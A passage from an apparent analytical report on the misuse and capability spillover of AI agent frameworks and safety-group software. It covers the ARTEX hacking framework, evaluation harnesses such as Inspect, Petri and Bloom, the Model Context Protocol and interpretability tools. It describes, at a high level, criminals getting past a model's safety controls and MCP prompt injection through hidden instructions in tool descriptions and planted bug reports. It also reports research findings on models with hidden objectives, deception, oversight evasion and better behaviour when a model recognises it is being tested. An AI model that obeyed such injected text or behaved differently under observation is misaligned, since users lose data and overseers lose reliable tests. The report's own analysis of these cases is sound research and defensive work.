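One version of the FBI alert describes the 2,250 figure as the number of accounts the attackers could access, but the version reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) refers only to attempted sign-ins. That agrees with Microsoft's description in The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). Attempts can far outnumber break-ins, as with Vapor Panda, which planted malware at fewer than one in twenty of its targets.

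Even so, these campaigns suggest that the harm formula assumed too small an effect when it had each newly equipped attacker double its attacks. If an agent framework let each of them make ten times as many, g would be 0.9 in the original example, and defenders would have to prevent 47% of attacks to break even, but a perfect fix prevented only 15%. Both multipliers are invented, and the multiplier should count successful attacks, which probably grow more slowly than attempts. But a tool that works on hundreds of targets in parallel could plausibly more than double successful attacks.

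The FBI followed up on December 5 with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is what US agencies now call AI.) The document describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks, and adds law enforcement to the list of targets. CISA had already published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which names ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators.

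Neither agency says how much harm the tools have done. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI named no victims and announced no arrests. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected. CISA's undisclosed count may also include failed attempts.

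### What the withdrawal achieved

Intezer, the company behind the 2020 study of tools in malware, counted 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles that appeared in internet scans between June 1 and November 24, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Only 831 of them appeared before ARTEX was withdrawn.

Intezer counted 8,427 internet addresses, not attackers, so a console that moved to a new server counts twice, and the typical console was reachable for only eight days. Many of the consoles belong to researchers and security testers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported in November that at least a tenth of the exposed copies then known were in use alongside other malicious tools. This is an imperfect sign of crime, because authorized testers use many of the same tools as criminals.

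Intezer's total is also cumulative, so it can't be compared directly with the FBI's 1,600. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports that the search company Censys found 1,465 exposed hosts at around the same time. The most comparable figure in Intezer's data is the roughly 4,200 consoles online in the last week of its count. The methods differ, but ARTEX was clearly still spreading in late November.

Withdrawing the code therefore did not stop it from spreading. It is less clear whether the withdrawal made things worse, as the headline might suggest, because use was already growing fast. Fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week in August, which leaves nearly 800 for the roughly five weeks before October 8, or about 150 a week. After the withdrawal, the average was about 1,130 a week.

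In those weeks, somebody also published an English translation of ARTEX on GitHub, on the day the original disappeared, which opened the tool to many people who could not read Chinese. By November 24 the translation had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). The original had at most about 2,000 stars after ten weeks. Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Google and the FBI also published warnings about ARTEX during those weeks, which helped defenders recognize the tool but also publicized that it worked. Some of the new consoles must belong to security staff who installed it after reading the news, so the proportion run by attackers may have fallen while the total rose.

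The withdrawal may have had some effect that a count of consoles would not show, because the developer stopped improving the free version and the people who maintain the forks may be less capable. But a developer who gives up the main copy can no longer add safeguards that ordinary users would receive with the next update.

ARTEX is a discouraging example for anyone who plans to release a tool, watch for misuse and withdraw it if necessary. Attackers began using it within weeks, but the developer acted only in October, after the abuse became public. By then hundreds of consoles were running. Withdrawing it earlier would have left fewer copies, but one copy was enough to start the English version.

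### Cairn, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI

Cairn is another open-source framework for penetration testing. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes how it was abused. Human operators used it for 25 operations in August and September. According to Zorz's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), they obtained access or data at 10 of at least 19 organizations. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) points out that the researchers could not connect every operation with a target. The attackers may therefore have failed at other organizations, so their success rate may be lower than the roughly half these figures suggest.

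PentAGI and Cairn were both online before June, so attackers could choose between at least two free frameworks of this kind before ARTEX existed. Yet ARTEX, the newest of the frameworks that Intezer compared, became by far the most widely deployed. Its users presumably found it better or easier to use, or had simply heard of it. If it was better or easier, ARTEX gave attackers something they lacked, but if they chose it mostly because it was well known, they might have done similar damage with PentAGI.

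Companies, like individuals, cannot recall code they have released. CyberStrikeAI's owner, the Chinese security company ThreatBook, discontinued it in November. By then it had more than 1,300 forks, any of which could become the new main version, as the English translation of ARTEX did.

### Agents that nobody built for hacking

ARTEX is a poor match for most of what safety-motivated organizations publish, because its developer designed it to break into computers. General-purpose agent software is the closest match, and attackers have used it too. Examples include Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research; OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own computers; and DeepSeek Harness. People mostly use these tools for help with programming, email or research.

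In October, Unit 42 described one such case in *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026), involving Hermes Agent and DeepSeek. A criminal got around a model's safety controls and used AI to coordinate several kinds of crime, including stealing passwords, copying databases and planning fraud against internet phone services. An agent that can plan a programming project can evidently also help someone plan a series of crimes, and this person didn't need a separate tool for each kind.

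Nobody seems to know how common this is. None of the five frameworks CISA names is a general-purpose agent, which may mean that attackers prefer specialized tools or that general ones are harder to notice. Researchers can look for ARTEX consoles because hardly anyone runs one except to attack or test a system, but they can't infer anything about an owner's intentions from a copy of OpenClaw on a rented server.

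The huge number of innocent users also affects how to interpret a few criminal cases. As with RAR, a compression program common in ransomware cases, a list of cases doesn't show how much worse the tool made the attacks. But general-purpose agents do much more of an attacker's work than RAR does, so the comparison is limited.

None of the tools in this section is known to come from an AI safety group. An individual engineer built ARTEX, a security company owned CyberStrikeAI, and AI companies and independent programmers made the general-purpose agents. These cases show what could happen to a safety group's agent framework, but they are not evidence that such groups' tools have already helped attackers.

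### How much the framework adds to the model

ARTEX users connect it to a language model from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, because it doesn't contain one. DeepSeek Flash models were by far the most common on the attacker-controlled copies that researchers examined. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards against use in attacks.

Because a model and a framework each make the other more useful, there is no correct way to divide the harm between them, or to blame most of it on the model. Suppose a gang could break into two companies a month by hand, four with a model in a chat window, or ten with the same model inside a framework. Without the framework there would be six fewer break-ins, and without the model there would be eight fewer, since a framework does nothing alone. Those reductions add up to fourteen, although AI accounts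 for only eight of the ten break-ins.

How much a publisher's new framework adds depends on what the gang would have used otherwise. If the next best free framework would have given it nine break-ins a month, the new release added one. If there was no other framework, the release added six. The five tools on CISA's list and the general-purpose agents suggest that an average new framework is now close to the first case.

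The timing of the attacks suggests that models matter a great deal. Attackers were already misusing HexStrike AI in September 2025. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dates the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks to September 2026. That same month, according to *ARTEX and Friends* (Google, 2026), Google's researchers noticed that the more advanced attackers were starting to move from simple prompts to agents. Public frameworks had existed for at least a year before the attacks became common, and the models improved greatly in that year. However, ARTEX also appeared shortly before the rise, so its release could also explain the timing.

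*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) gives better evidence that frameworks matter too. With permission, ten professionals and seven AI agents looked for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers' own framework, ARTEMIS (unrelated to ARTEX), came second overall, beating nine of the ten professionals. It found nine real flaws, and 82% of its reports were valid. Existing frameworks with comparable models, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex, did worse than most of the professionals.

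With the models of late 2025, a good framework could turn a mediocre tester into an excellent one. Frameworks may matter less now, because stronger models need less help planning and recovering from mistakes. The criminal use of Hermes Agent fits this, since nobody had adapted it for breaking into computers. If the trend continues, a framework that seems dangerous when it is released may be almost irrelevant two years later. In the meantime, though, each stronger model makes existing copies of ARTEX more capable without any change to their code.

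### Published techniques as training data

IBM's X-Force security team argues that when security researchers publish a technique, their articles and code end up in the data that companies use to train language models. A model can then explain the technique, adapt it or carry it out for someone who has never read the original. Publishing used to help mainly attackers who could find and understand a technical article, but now it may also help people who can only describe what they want.

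If IBM is right, attackers' limited absorption capacity protects us less than it did, because an agent can supply much of the understanding that attackers in Litvak's study lacked. Attackers already let agents handle older tools. The FBI found ARTEX's agents installing the public framework AdaptixC2, and *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) also describes agents that relied on standard tools.

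The argument is weaker as a reason to withhold any particular release. Models have already learned from three decades of published attacks, so one more description of a well-known method adds almost nothing. CISA's guidance supports this, because it says the agents use the same techniques against the same flaws as before. The case for withholding a new technique is much stronger. But a model can read a newly published article during an attack, so keeping the article out of the training data would achieve little unless it also stayed off the public internet.

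AI models also train on published frameworks. A model that has learned from ARTEX and its thousands of forks could probably help a programmer write something similar, even if every public copy disappeared. A new framework would then help attackers less than it once did, because more of them could write their own. Undoing a release by withdrawing the code would also be even harder.

Defenders can ask the same models how an unfamiliar attack works and how to stop it. As with patches, though, this protects only people who ask and then act on the answer.

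### The defenders' side

The agents use no new techniques, so the standard precautions still work, such as installing patches, requiring a second login step that phishing can't defeat, and taking unnecessary systems off the internet. In the formula, e is high because these precautions are effective, but r is low for the same reasons that patching is slow. That low uptake is more dangerous when an agent can try every neglected server.

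Agents are also noisy, making bursts of requests that no human could type and often setting off alarms. In some of the ARTEX attacks, ordinary security software on the victims' computers blocked the agents when they tried to spread. Many attackers don't disguise the tool either. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the word "artex" can appear in the labels that the tool sends to a victim's server. Litvak recommended this kind of recognizable mark, but attackers can change the labels. Intezer could count the consoles only because the forks had kept the original's icon.

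Noise helps defenders less when the attack is over quickly. Roth notes that an alert may arrive within seconds while people still need an hour to decide whether to shut down an important system. The FBI therefore advises organizations to let software take the first steps automatically, such as cancelling a stolen password or disconnecting a computer, and to have staff review them afterwards. A false alarm will then sometimes lock out a doctor or stop a factory's orders. An attacker's agent can make a hundred mistakes without harming the attacker. This is perhaps one reason why the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do.

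Defenders can at least use agents to test their own systems. The FBI recommends automated testing because occasional tests by people don't prepare an organization for automated attacks. Some versions of the agent ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional tester. At that price, an organization that can't afford a yearly test by a professional might be able to run an automated one every month. However, ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the human testers and struggled with programs operated by clicking on a screen. The organization would still need someone to sort the real findings from the false ones and repair the weaknesses.

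Running a public hacking framework can put its users at risk. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that two security teams showed that a system under attack by ARTEX can run code inside the part of the tool that stores passwords and keys. Defenders might use this against criminals, but an honest tester who examines a hostile or already compromised system could lose a client's passwords the same way.

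Many of the 8,427 consoles belonged to people with legitimate reasons to run ARTEX, and some of them presumably used it to find and fix weaknesses. Nobody has counted those fixes. An FBI alert mentions the victims in South Korea, but a bank that tested itself with ARTEX in September and fixed the same kind of weakness would have had no reason to tell anyone.

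## Training libraries, evaluation harnesses and agent software from safety groups

The agents that attackers used in 2026 came from companies and individual programmers. AI safety groups have also published a good deal of software, but the public record of it is mostly lists of users, which are better evidence about capability spillover than about misuse.

### EleutherAI

EleutherAI has the longest record. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to rebuild OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in the open. It is now a non-profit institute with 15 staff, and one of its aims is to let people outside a handful of companies study large models.

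EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* (2021) responds to outsiders' frequent objection that a public copy of GPT-3 would be dangerous. Its main argument is that some safety research, especially interpretability, requires access to the model itself. GPT-3 had not caused a catastrophe, so models of that size gave researchers a chance to learn before more dangerous ones arrived. The essay also argues that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed how simple the method was, and that the few actors who would cause nearly all the harm could afford to build their own model. In the harm formula, this means that qA is close to 1 for those actors.

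The essay adds that if volunteers with donated computing power could build such a model, almost anyone could. But when the volunteers released their largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, they described a year of chip shortages and tedious debugging (EleutherAI, 2022). The model had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

*Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished its model two months sooner, with a 90% interval of one to six months. Meta would have finished OPT-175B only two weeks sooner, because it had more engineers, and they were more experienced. These are one person's estimates, but the difference between them is plausible. It suggests that a public training library helps small groups catch up more than it helps leading companies pull ahead.

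EleutherAI published its training code as GPT-NeoX, a library that collects techniques for training large models in one place. EleutherAI says the aim is partly to "accelerate research into large-scale training". Its users include Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University and the AI companies Stability AI and Together.ai. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded 1,072 forks of the library.

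Some of these users would have managed without GPT-NeoX, which added convenience and some optimizations to two libraries that NVIDIA and Microsoft had already made public. Still, in the 2021 essay, EleutherAI said it would never release a model of unprecedented size, since nobody could know what it might do. It can't enforce that limit on people who use GPT-NeoX, who can train a model as large as they can pay for.

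The group's other widely used release is the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which runs hundreds of tests on a model in a standard way. Researchers had often worded the same test differently, so their scores were hard to compare. According to EleutherAI's *lm-eval*, the harness runs Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and dozens of organizations use it internally, including NVIDIA, Cohere and Nous Research, the company behind Hermes Agent. The list of users in the 2026 release is the same as in a 2024 copy, so it shows who had adopted the harness by 2024, not who relies on it now.

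The companies on that list build AI commercially, so the harness's use in capabilities work is well documented. Its use in safety work is documented less precisely. EleutherAI reports more than 200 papers from its research and more than 100 million downloads of its models, but it doesn't separate safety work from other work.

GPT-NeoX has an Apache 2.0 licence, and the harness has an MIT licence, according to VIPS's *EleutherAI lm-evaluation-harness*. Both licences let anyone, from a university safety group to a company racing to build stronger AI, use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the legal notices.

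### Conjecture

Leahy later co-founded Conjecture, an AI alignment company that took nearly the opposite approach. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) gives five examples of information that employees should presume dangerous, and the first is code that trains networks faster. Parts of GPT-NeoX fit this description. The policy even covers letting outsiders know that Conjecture is interested in a published technique for faster training, because that would draw attention to the technique.

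Every project at Conjecture was to be secret, private or public. A secret project had a written list of the people who knew about it, and a private one could be shared within named groups. Any new technical or conceptual project that might conceivably improve capabilities started as secret. Something could become public only if everyone on the project agreed and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved.

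The policy justifies such tight limits with a calculation. If each of 30 employees independently has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.95^30, or about 21%. At 99% each it is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%. Telling everyone a secret, even in a small company, is therefore likely to lead to a leak.

Conjecture acknowledged in its policy that secrecy can hinder progress, because alignment researchers work better when they can discuss their research and nearly all ideas are useful mainly because they prompt other ideas. It planned to ask outsiders for approval, including Paul Christiano, who a year later wanted ARC Evals to share much more about its agents.

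Outsiders can't easily tell whether the policy slowed anyone down, because they can't see the work that stayed secret. Applied strictly, the policy would have held back most of the tools in this section. For example, a harness that helps researchers test models faster could conceivably help developers improve those models, and under the policy that possibility is enough reason to start the work in secret.

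### Inspect and Vivaria

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its evaluation harness, Inspect, under an MIT licence in May 2024. It did so to build trust and encourage others to take part, according to OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024). The institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* (June 2026) reports that more than 240 people have since contributed code. A companion project, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests.

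Several safety organizations are documented users of Inspect. Apollo Research switched to it after a three-month trial, expecting it to gain features that would have taken Apollo months to build. *Inspect Evals*, a funding proposal from Arcadia Impact, which maintains the tests, lists as users the research institute RAND, METR, and CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI. CAISI based its version of Cybench, a test of hacking ability, on the public one.

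METR is moving its work from Vivaria, its older open-source tool, to Inspect. It now maintains *Inspect Hawk*, a platform that runs Inspect tests on cloud computers, isolates each run and stores the results. METR's engineers still build infrastructure, but they no longer have to maintain a complete harness.

With the June 2026 playbook, AISI's release also covers the systems around the harness. The playbook explains how AISI isolates untrusted code, controls spending on commercial models and runs the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. AISI published it because every team that attempts serious evaluation has had to solve these problems from scratch. A startup that wants to run thousands of agents at once has to solve most of them too, so the playbook probably has a wider audience than its title suggests.

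### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic's two public testing tools are aimed more narrowly at safety. To use Petri, released in October 2025, a researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation. An "auditor" model then simulates the user and any software the tested model tries to call, and a "judge" model scores the conversation for bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri* reports a trial with 14 leading models and 111 instructions, which drew out deception, attempts to escape oversight and help with misuse.

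Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. AISI, the most important outside user, made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit founded by Inspect's creator, so that people would see the results as neutral. Petri has an MIT licence, according to The Rundown AI's *Petri at a glance*.

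Researchers can use Petri to find unexpected problems and Bloom to measure how often a known problem occurs. They describe a behaviour, and Bloom generates many situations that might provoke it, simulates them and scores the results. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models for four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, after only a few days of preparation. They wanted to spare researchers the engineering work that such tests require.

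They also checked whether Bloom's scores were accurate. They instructed models to show ten odd habits, and the scores distinguished nine of these altered models from the originals. The exception was self-promotion, which the original model already showed about as often. On 40 conversations that people had also rated, the best judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. That is good agreement, but the sample is small and the team had refined its prompts while reviewing this judge's mistakes.

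These tools have less obvious benefits for a company that cares only about capabilities. A model that deceives or flatters its users is a worse product, so fixing those faults could increase sales and pay for more research. But this link to general AI progress is far weaker than a training library's.

Misuse is a more direct concern. Petri searches for conversations in which a model helps with something harmful, and a criminal could run the same search to find one to copy. The model's maker can search first and retrain the model, but this doesn't protect open weights that people have already downloaded, because the maker can't update those copies.

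### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic's most widely adopted release of this kind is probably the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Anthropic published it with open-source code in November 2024. To give models access to a calendar, for example, a developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which lists the calendar's functions. Any AI application that supports MCP can read the list and let its model call those functions.

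A common standard saves more work as the number of products grows. Connecting ten AI applications to fifty services could otherwise take up to 500 connectors, one for each pair. With the standard, each product needs only one piece of connecting software, 60 in total.

Anthropic presented MCP mainly as a way to make models more useful, not safer. OpenAI and Google announced support for it within about five months, making it the clearest case here of competitors adopting a safety-motivated organization's software to improve their products. Late in 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software projects. This probably helped MCP spread further, because competitors are more comfortable building on a standard that Anthropic doesn't control.

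MCP also exposed its users to new attacks. A model reads a server's list of functions as ordinary text, so a malicious author can hide instructions in a function's description and the model may follow them. In 2025 security researchers showed that a planted bug report in a public GitHub project could lead a connected agent to reveal material from its owner's private projects. The same year, somebody published an email-sending MCP server that secretly copied each message to an outside address.

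These attacks targeted people who had installed a released tool. The harm formula doesn't include them because it covers only attacks that people carry out with such a tool. The standard's new owner can improve it for everyone, but thousands of independent developers write the servers, and each has to fix their own.

### Saved engineering time

Tools like these can cause capability spillover in at least three ways, and the simplest is that free software saves work. If a company can download a good harness for testing its models, the engineers who would have written one can work on the models instead, and progress speeds up by whatever they achieve in the time saved.

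Several recent AI engineering projects use Inspect. Hugging Face's *Evaluating agents with Inspect AI* shows users of OpenEnv, an open-source library for training agents, how to test a newly trained model with Inspect on tasks held back from training. The AI company Thinking Machines connects its paid training service, Tinker, to Inspect for standard tests. *openbench*, which tests models from more than 30 providers, also runs on Inspect.

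So people who build models use a safety institute's harness in that work. None of these sources measures the time saved, and it may be small. Thinking Machines' *Tinker Cookbook* includes the company's own testing framework, which supports 12 tests, so the company could evidently have done without Inspect. OpenEnv's developers could have used EleutherAI's harness. When several good harnesses are free, losing any one of them would slow a developer down only a little.

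GPT-NeoX in 2022 and MCP in 2024 had fewer substitutes and probably saved their users more work. A tool that fills a gap for safety researchers is likely to fill it for everyone else too, which is awkward for the organizations that publish such tools.

### Tests that become targets

A published test can also influence what developers work on, because they run it on each new version of a model and keep the changes that raise the score. The model becomes more capable if the test measures a real ability. But if the model only learns the peculiarities of the test, its score rises without any gain in that ability, and safety researchers lose a measurement they relied on.

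The Tinker Cookbook, a current example, includes tests that can run automatically during training, so a developer can see after each stage whether the scores have gone up. Two of them, MMLU-Pro and MATH-500, are based on tests that Dan Hendrycks, who now directs the Center for AI Safety, published with colleagues in 2020 and 2021. Knowledge and mathematics would have been obvious goals without him, but his tests gave developers a convenient way to measure progress.

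Evaluation harnesses make it easier for AI developers to pursue higher scores on a test, even when the harness's own developers didn't write the test. UK AISI says that Inspect Evals contains most of the tests that leading developers commonly report, and public rankings like the Open LLM Leaderboard give developers an incentive to score highest.

Jay Bailey, technical head of Inspect Evals, suggests that before publishing a test, a group should ask whether it would mind AI companies training on it or optimizing for it. The group might mind if the test covered advanced mathematics, and would then have to decide whether knowing more about models' abilities was worth the risk. It might want companies to train on or optimize for a test of moral reasoning under uncertainty.

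Claude used Anthropic's automated alignment harness to train models towards better scores on a safety test, which is an example of the second answer in practice. This is good if the model becomes more honest. But it might only learn how to score well on the test, which would be bad, and we can't tell which happened from the score alone.

Publishing a test generator instead of a fixed set of tests may help with contaminated training data. Fixed questions on the internet can end up in the text that later models learn from, which Anthropic gives as one reason for Bloom, its test generator. Bloom writes new situations each time, so a model can't simply memorize the answers, but a determined developer could still train a model against Bloom itself.

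### Tests reused for training

Developers can train a model directly on automatically scored tests, as well as use them to guide training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training library adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. An agent test already includes a task, a sandbox for the model to work in and a program that scores the result, so a developer only has to send the score to the training library instead of to a report.

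Several companies now design their software for both evaluation and training. Prime Intellect, an AI company, publishes a framework that uses the same tasks and scoring rules for evaluation and reinforcement learning. It also runs a public collection of such tasks, and Thinking Machines offers a recipe for training on all the text-based ones. Hugging Face's *Exploring Environments Hub* (2025) describes how exploring the collection led to training a model.

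*kernelbench tinker* turns a test into training material. KernelBench tests how well models write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips. The project connects KernelBench's problems and checks to Tinker so that a model can learn from them. A model that learns to write good kernels can make AI run faster. KernelBench did not come from a safety group, though.

Documented cases of developers training on a safety group's own tests are harder to find, but this is weak reassurance because companies seldom disclose which tasks they train on. Inspect Evals has an open licence and many automatically scored agent tasks, so a developer would face no significant technical or legal obstacle to training on them. OpenEnv already supports the reverse, using a training environment in an Inspect test, and Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* advises users to do this so that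 the training and test environments match.

The infrastructure may be more valuable to developers than the tests. One Thinking Machines recipe for training an agent on office-style tasks runs 32 sandboxes at once, allows up to 50 steps per attempt and uses a second model to judge the results. AISI's playbook covers similar isolation and scaling problems in evaluation. Developers who already train agents this way have solved these problems, but the playbook could save new developers a good deal of trial and error.

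Safety groups that write agent tests should probably worry more about developers training models on the tasks than about the tests saving developers time. Training on a well-made set of difficult tasks can make a model more capable, whereas a harness alone can't, and good tasks take experts a long time to write. Tests of AI research ability would be especially useful to a company trying to build a model that can do AI research.

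### The case for shared tools

Shared tools make results easier to compare, and AISI started Inspect Evals partly because the field lacked common standards of measurement. But results can still differ when people use the same tool. Gupta and colleagues found that Bloom's results could change a great deal depending on which model ran its conversations. In one test, they compared a model altered to have an odd habit with the original. The two models' scores differed by about one point on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 ran the conversations, and by about six when other models did. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask people to publish their settings along with their scores.

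Outsiders can also use shared tools to check what companies claim. The Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute, uses Inspect Evals in its *Evaluation Leaderboard* to compare models independently of the companies that make them. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to repeat a test from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and got the same ranking of four Claude models by how much each favoured itself. Anthropic published both results, so this is not an independent check, but anyone with access to the models can now attempt one.

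Without public evaluation tools, AI companies would still test their models with private ones, and outsiders would have to trust the results they reported. University groups often can't pay engineers to write a harness, as large companies can. Outsiders therefore need public evaluation tools more than companies do, which is the best reason to release them even if developers use them too. This reason applies less to GPT-NeoX, although researchers who study how models learn need to train some models, and it hardly applies to MCP.

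Small teams benefit most visibly. Students in a Cambridge safety programme wrote *inspect_wandb*, an add-on for comparing Inspect results online. *Extending Inspect Framework* says they wrote it because results were otherwise scattered across files. They could work on that problem because someone else had already written the harness. Arcadia Impact's proposal quotes Sid Black, an EleutherAI co-founder now at AISI, calling Inspect Evals "transformative" for his team. Arcadia collected such statements to raise money, so they are unlikely to include complaints.

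The same proposal describes the problems more openly. Users reported tests that crashed, gave wrong results without warning, or let models pass by cheating. Several government staff said they had to check the tests themselves before trusting them. An error in a shared test affects everyone who uses the test, although more people are also looking for errors.

In September 2025 the maintainers expected to have only about two-thirds of the programming time they needed to answer users promptly, and asked for $50,000 to cover the gap. Individual grantmakers provided the money, and two of them said a larger funder should take over. A company that trains models can fix a broken test for its own use, but a student who downloads it may never notice that the results are wrong.

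## Interpretability tools and findings

A behavioural test can catch a model lying, but researchers need interpretability tools to see what happened inside the network beforehand. Several groups have published such tools. One worry about these releases, which barely applies to evaluation harnesses, is that people who understand how a model works may also see how to build a better one.

### How the tools work

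A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Between layers, each token has a long list of numbers called activations. Two free libraries, TransformerLens and nnsight, let researchers write a few lines of code to save or replace the activations at a chosen layer while an open model runs. If replacing one set of activations changes the answer and replacing another doesn't, the first set probably mattered. nnsight can also run the experiment on a remote computer, which helps people whose own machines are too small for a large model.

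Raw activations are hard to read because the same number can take part in representing several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. In simplified form, it computes:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x is the list of activations, f is a much longer list of "features", and x̂ is the autoencoder's approximation of x, computed from f. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts W and b to make x̂ close to x while keeping nearly all of f at zero. For Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, x has 2,304 numbers, and f can have 16,384 or more. Since few features are active at once, a researcher can look at the texts that activate one of them and guess what it stands for, such as legal language or a rude tone.

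Google DeepMind (2024) compared these autoencoders to a microscope when it released hundreds of them as Gemma Scope. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Building it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, according to a company statement quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. Hardly any university could repeat that, so the release gave academic researchers tools they would otherwise have lacked, whereas a leading AI company could train its own.

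Circuit-tracing software, which Anthropic released in 2025, tracks how features influence one another from layer to layer. It uses transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but reproduce what part of a layer computes instead of copying its activations. The software produces a graph leading from the prompt to the answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active, then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered Sacramento. According to Goodfire's *under the hood of a reasoning model*, such research has also uncovered some of what happens inside a model when it does mental arithmetic or hallucinates (presents something false as fact).

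An autoencoder gives an incomplete picture of a model's activations because it never rebuilds them exactly, and the missing part may matter. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, DeepMind's interpretability team says it has deprioritized fundamental research on such tools, even though it was releasing a large new set of them.

### Safety uses

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find out what it was. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so their success can't be attributed entirely to the autoencoders used to examine its internals.

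Later that year Anthropic looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for activations that represented being tested. When the researchers suppressed them, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Some of its good behaviour had apparently depended on recognizing that it was being tested. Anthropic would have had difficulty learning this from the model's answers alone.

Google's *Gemma Scope* page suggests using the tools to study hallucinations and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. These are intended uses, and documented successes are still few. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), an interpretability researcher at Stanford, conceded that the field had not come close to making AI safer. Potts gave the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem from its behaviour, and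 OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody had to look inside the network. The Sonnet 4.5 result, which came out after Potts wrote this, partly answers this criticism because it changed how far people could trust a safety test.

### The 2023 argument over publishing

In 2023 alignment researchers debated whether to publish interpretability work at all. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, and Lawrence Chan concluded that the answer varies from case to case, depending on how much the work helps alignment relative to capabilities. They accepted that most advances in AI had come from trial and error and broad insights, with little detailed understanding of networks. But better interpretability tools would probably help with both alignment and capabilities, so the lack of harm so far might only mean that the tools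 were not yet good enough to be useful for either. They also expected a few publications to account for most of the effect, in which case a series of harmless papers would be little evidence that the next one will be harmless.

Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, wanted researchers to share insights that could significantly advance capabilities only within a network of people committed not to use them for that purpose. He supported interpretability research and guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights. But if the field ever learned enough to make a real difference to alignment, he expected it to stumble on serious capability improvements first. He also thought it much more important to stop people publishing direct capabilities research.

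Others replied that the danger was hypothetical. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post from the same year, offered the H3 architecture as a real example. A commenter answered that none of the earlier advances credited to interpretability had contributed to leading models or kept working as models grew. The commenter admitted that this was limited reassurance, because few advances of any kind last, so each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could have a very large effect.

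Two other commenters disagreed about whether a finding that could help both capabilities and alignment would help capabilities more. One argued that capabilities are easier to improve and have more people working on them, so they will get most of the benefit. The other pointed out that if there are many easy ways to improve capabilities, one more may add nothing, while a workable approach to a hard alignment problem could be extremely valuable. The second argument is sound, but it applies only to findings that provide such an approach, and the commenter conceded that most interpretability research might not.

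The past record may also be a poor guide because the economics are changing. Developers used to improve their models mostly by trying design changes and keeping what worked. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that as models get more expensive, each experiment costs more, so developers will have more reason to look for ideas in interpretability research.

### Hungry Hungry Hippos

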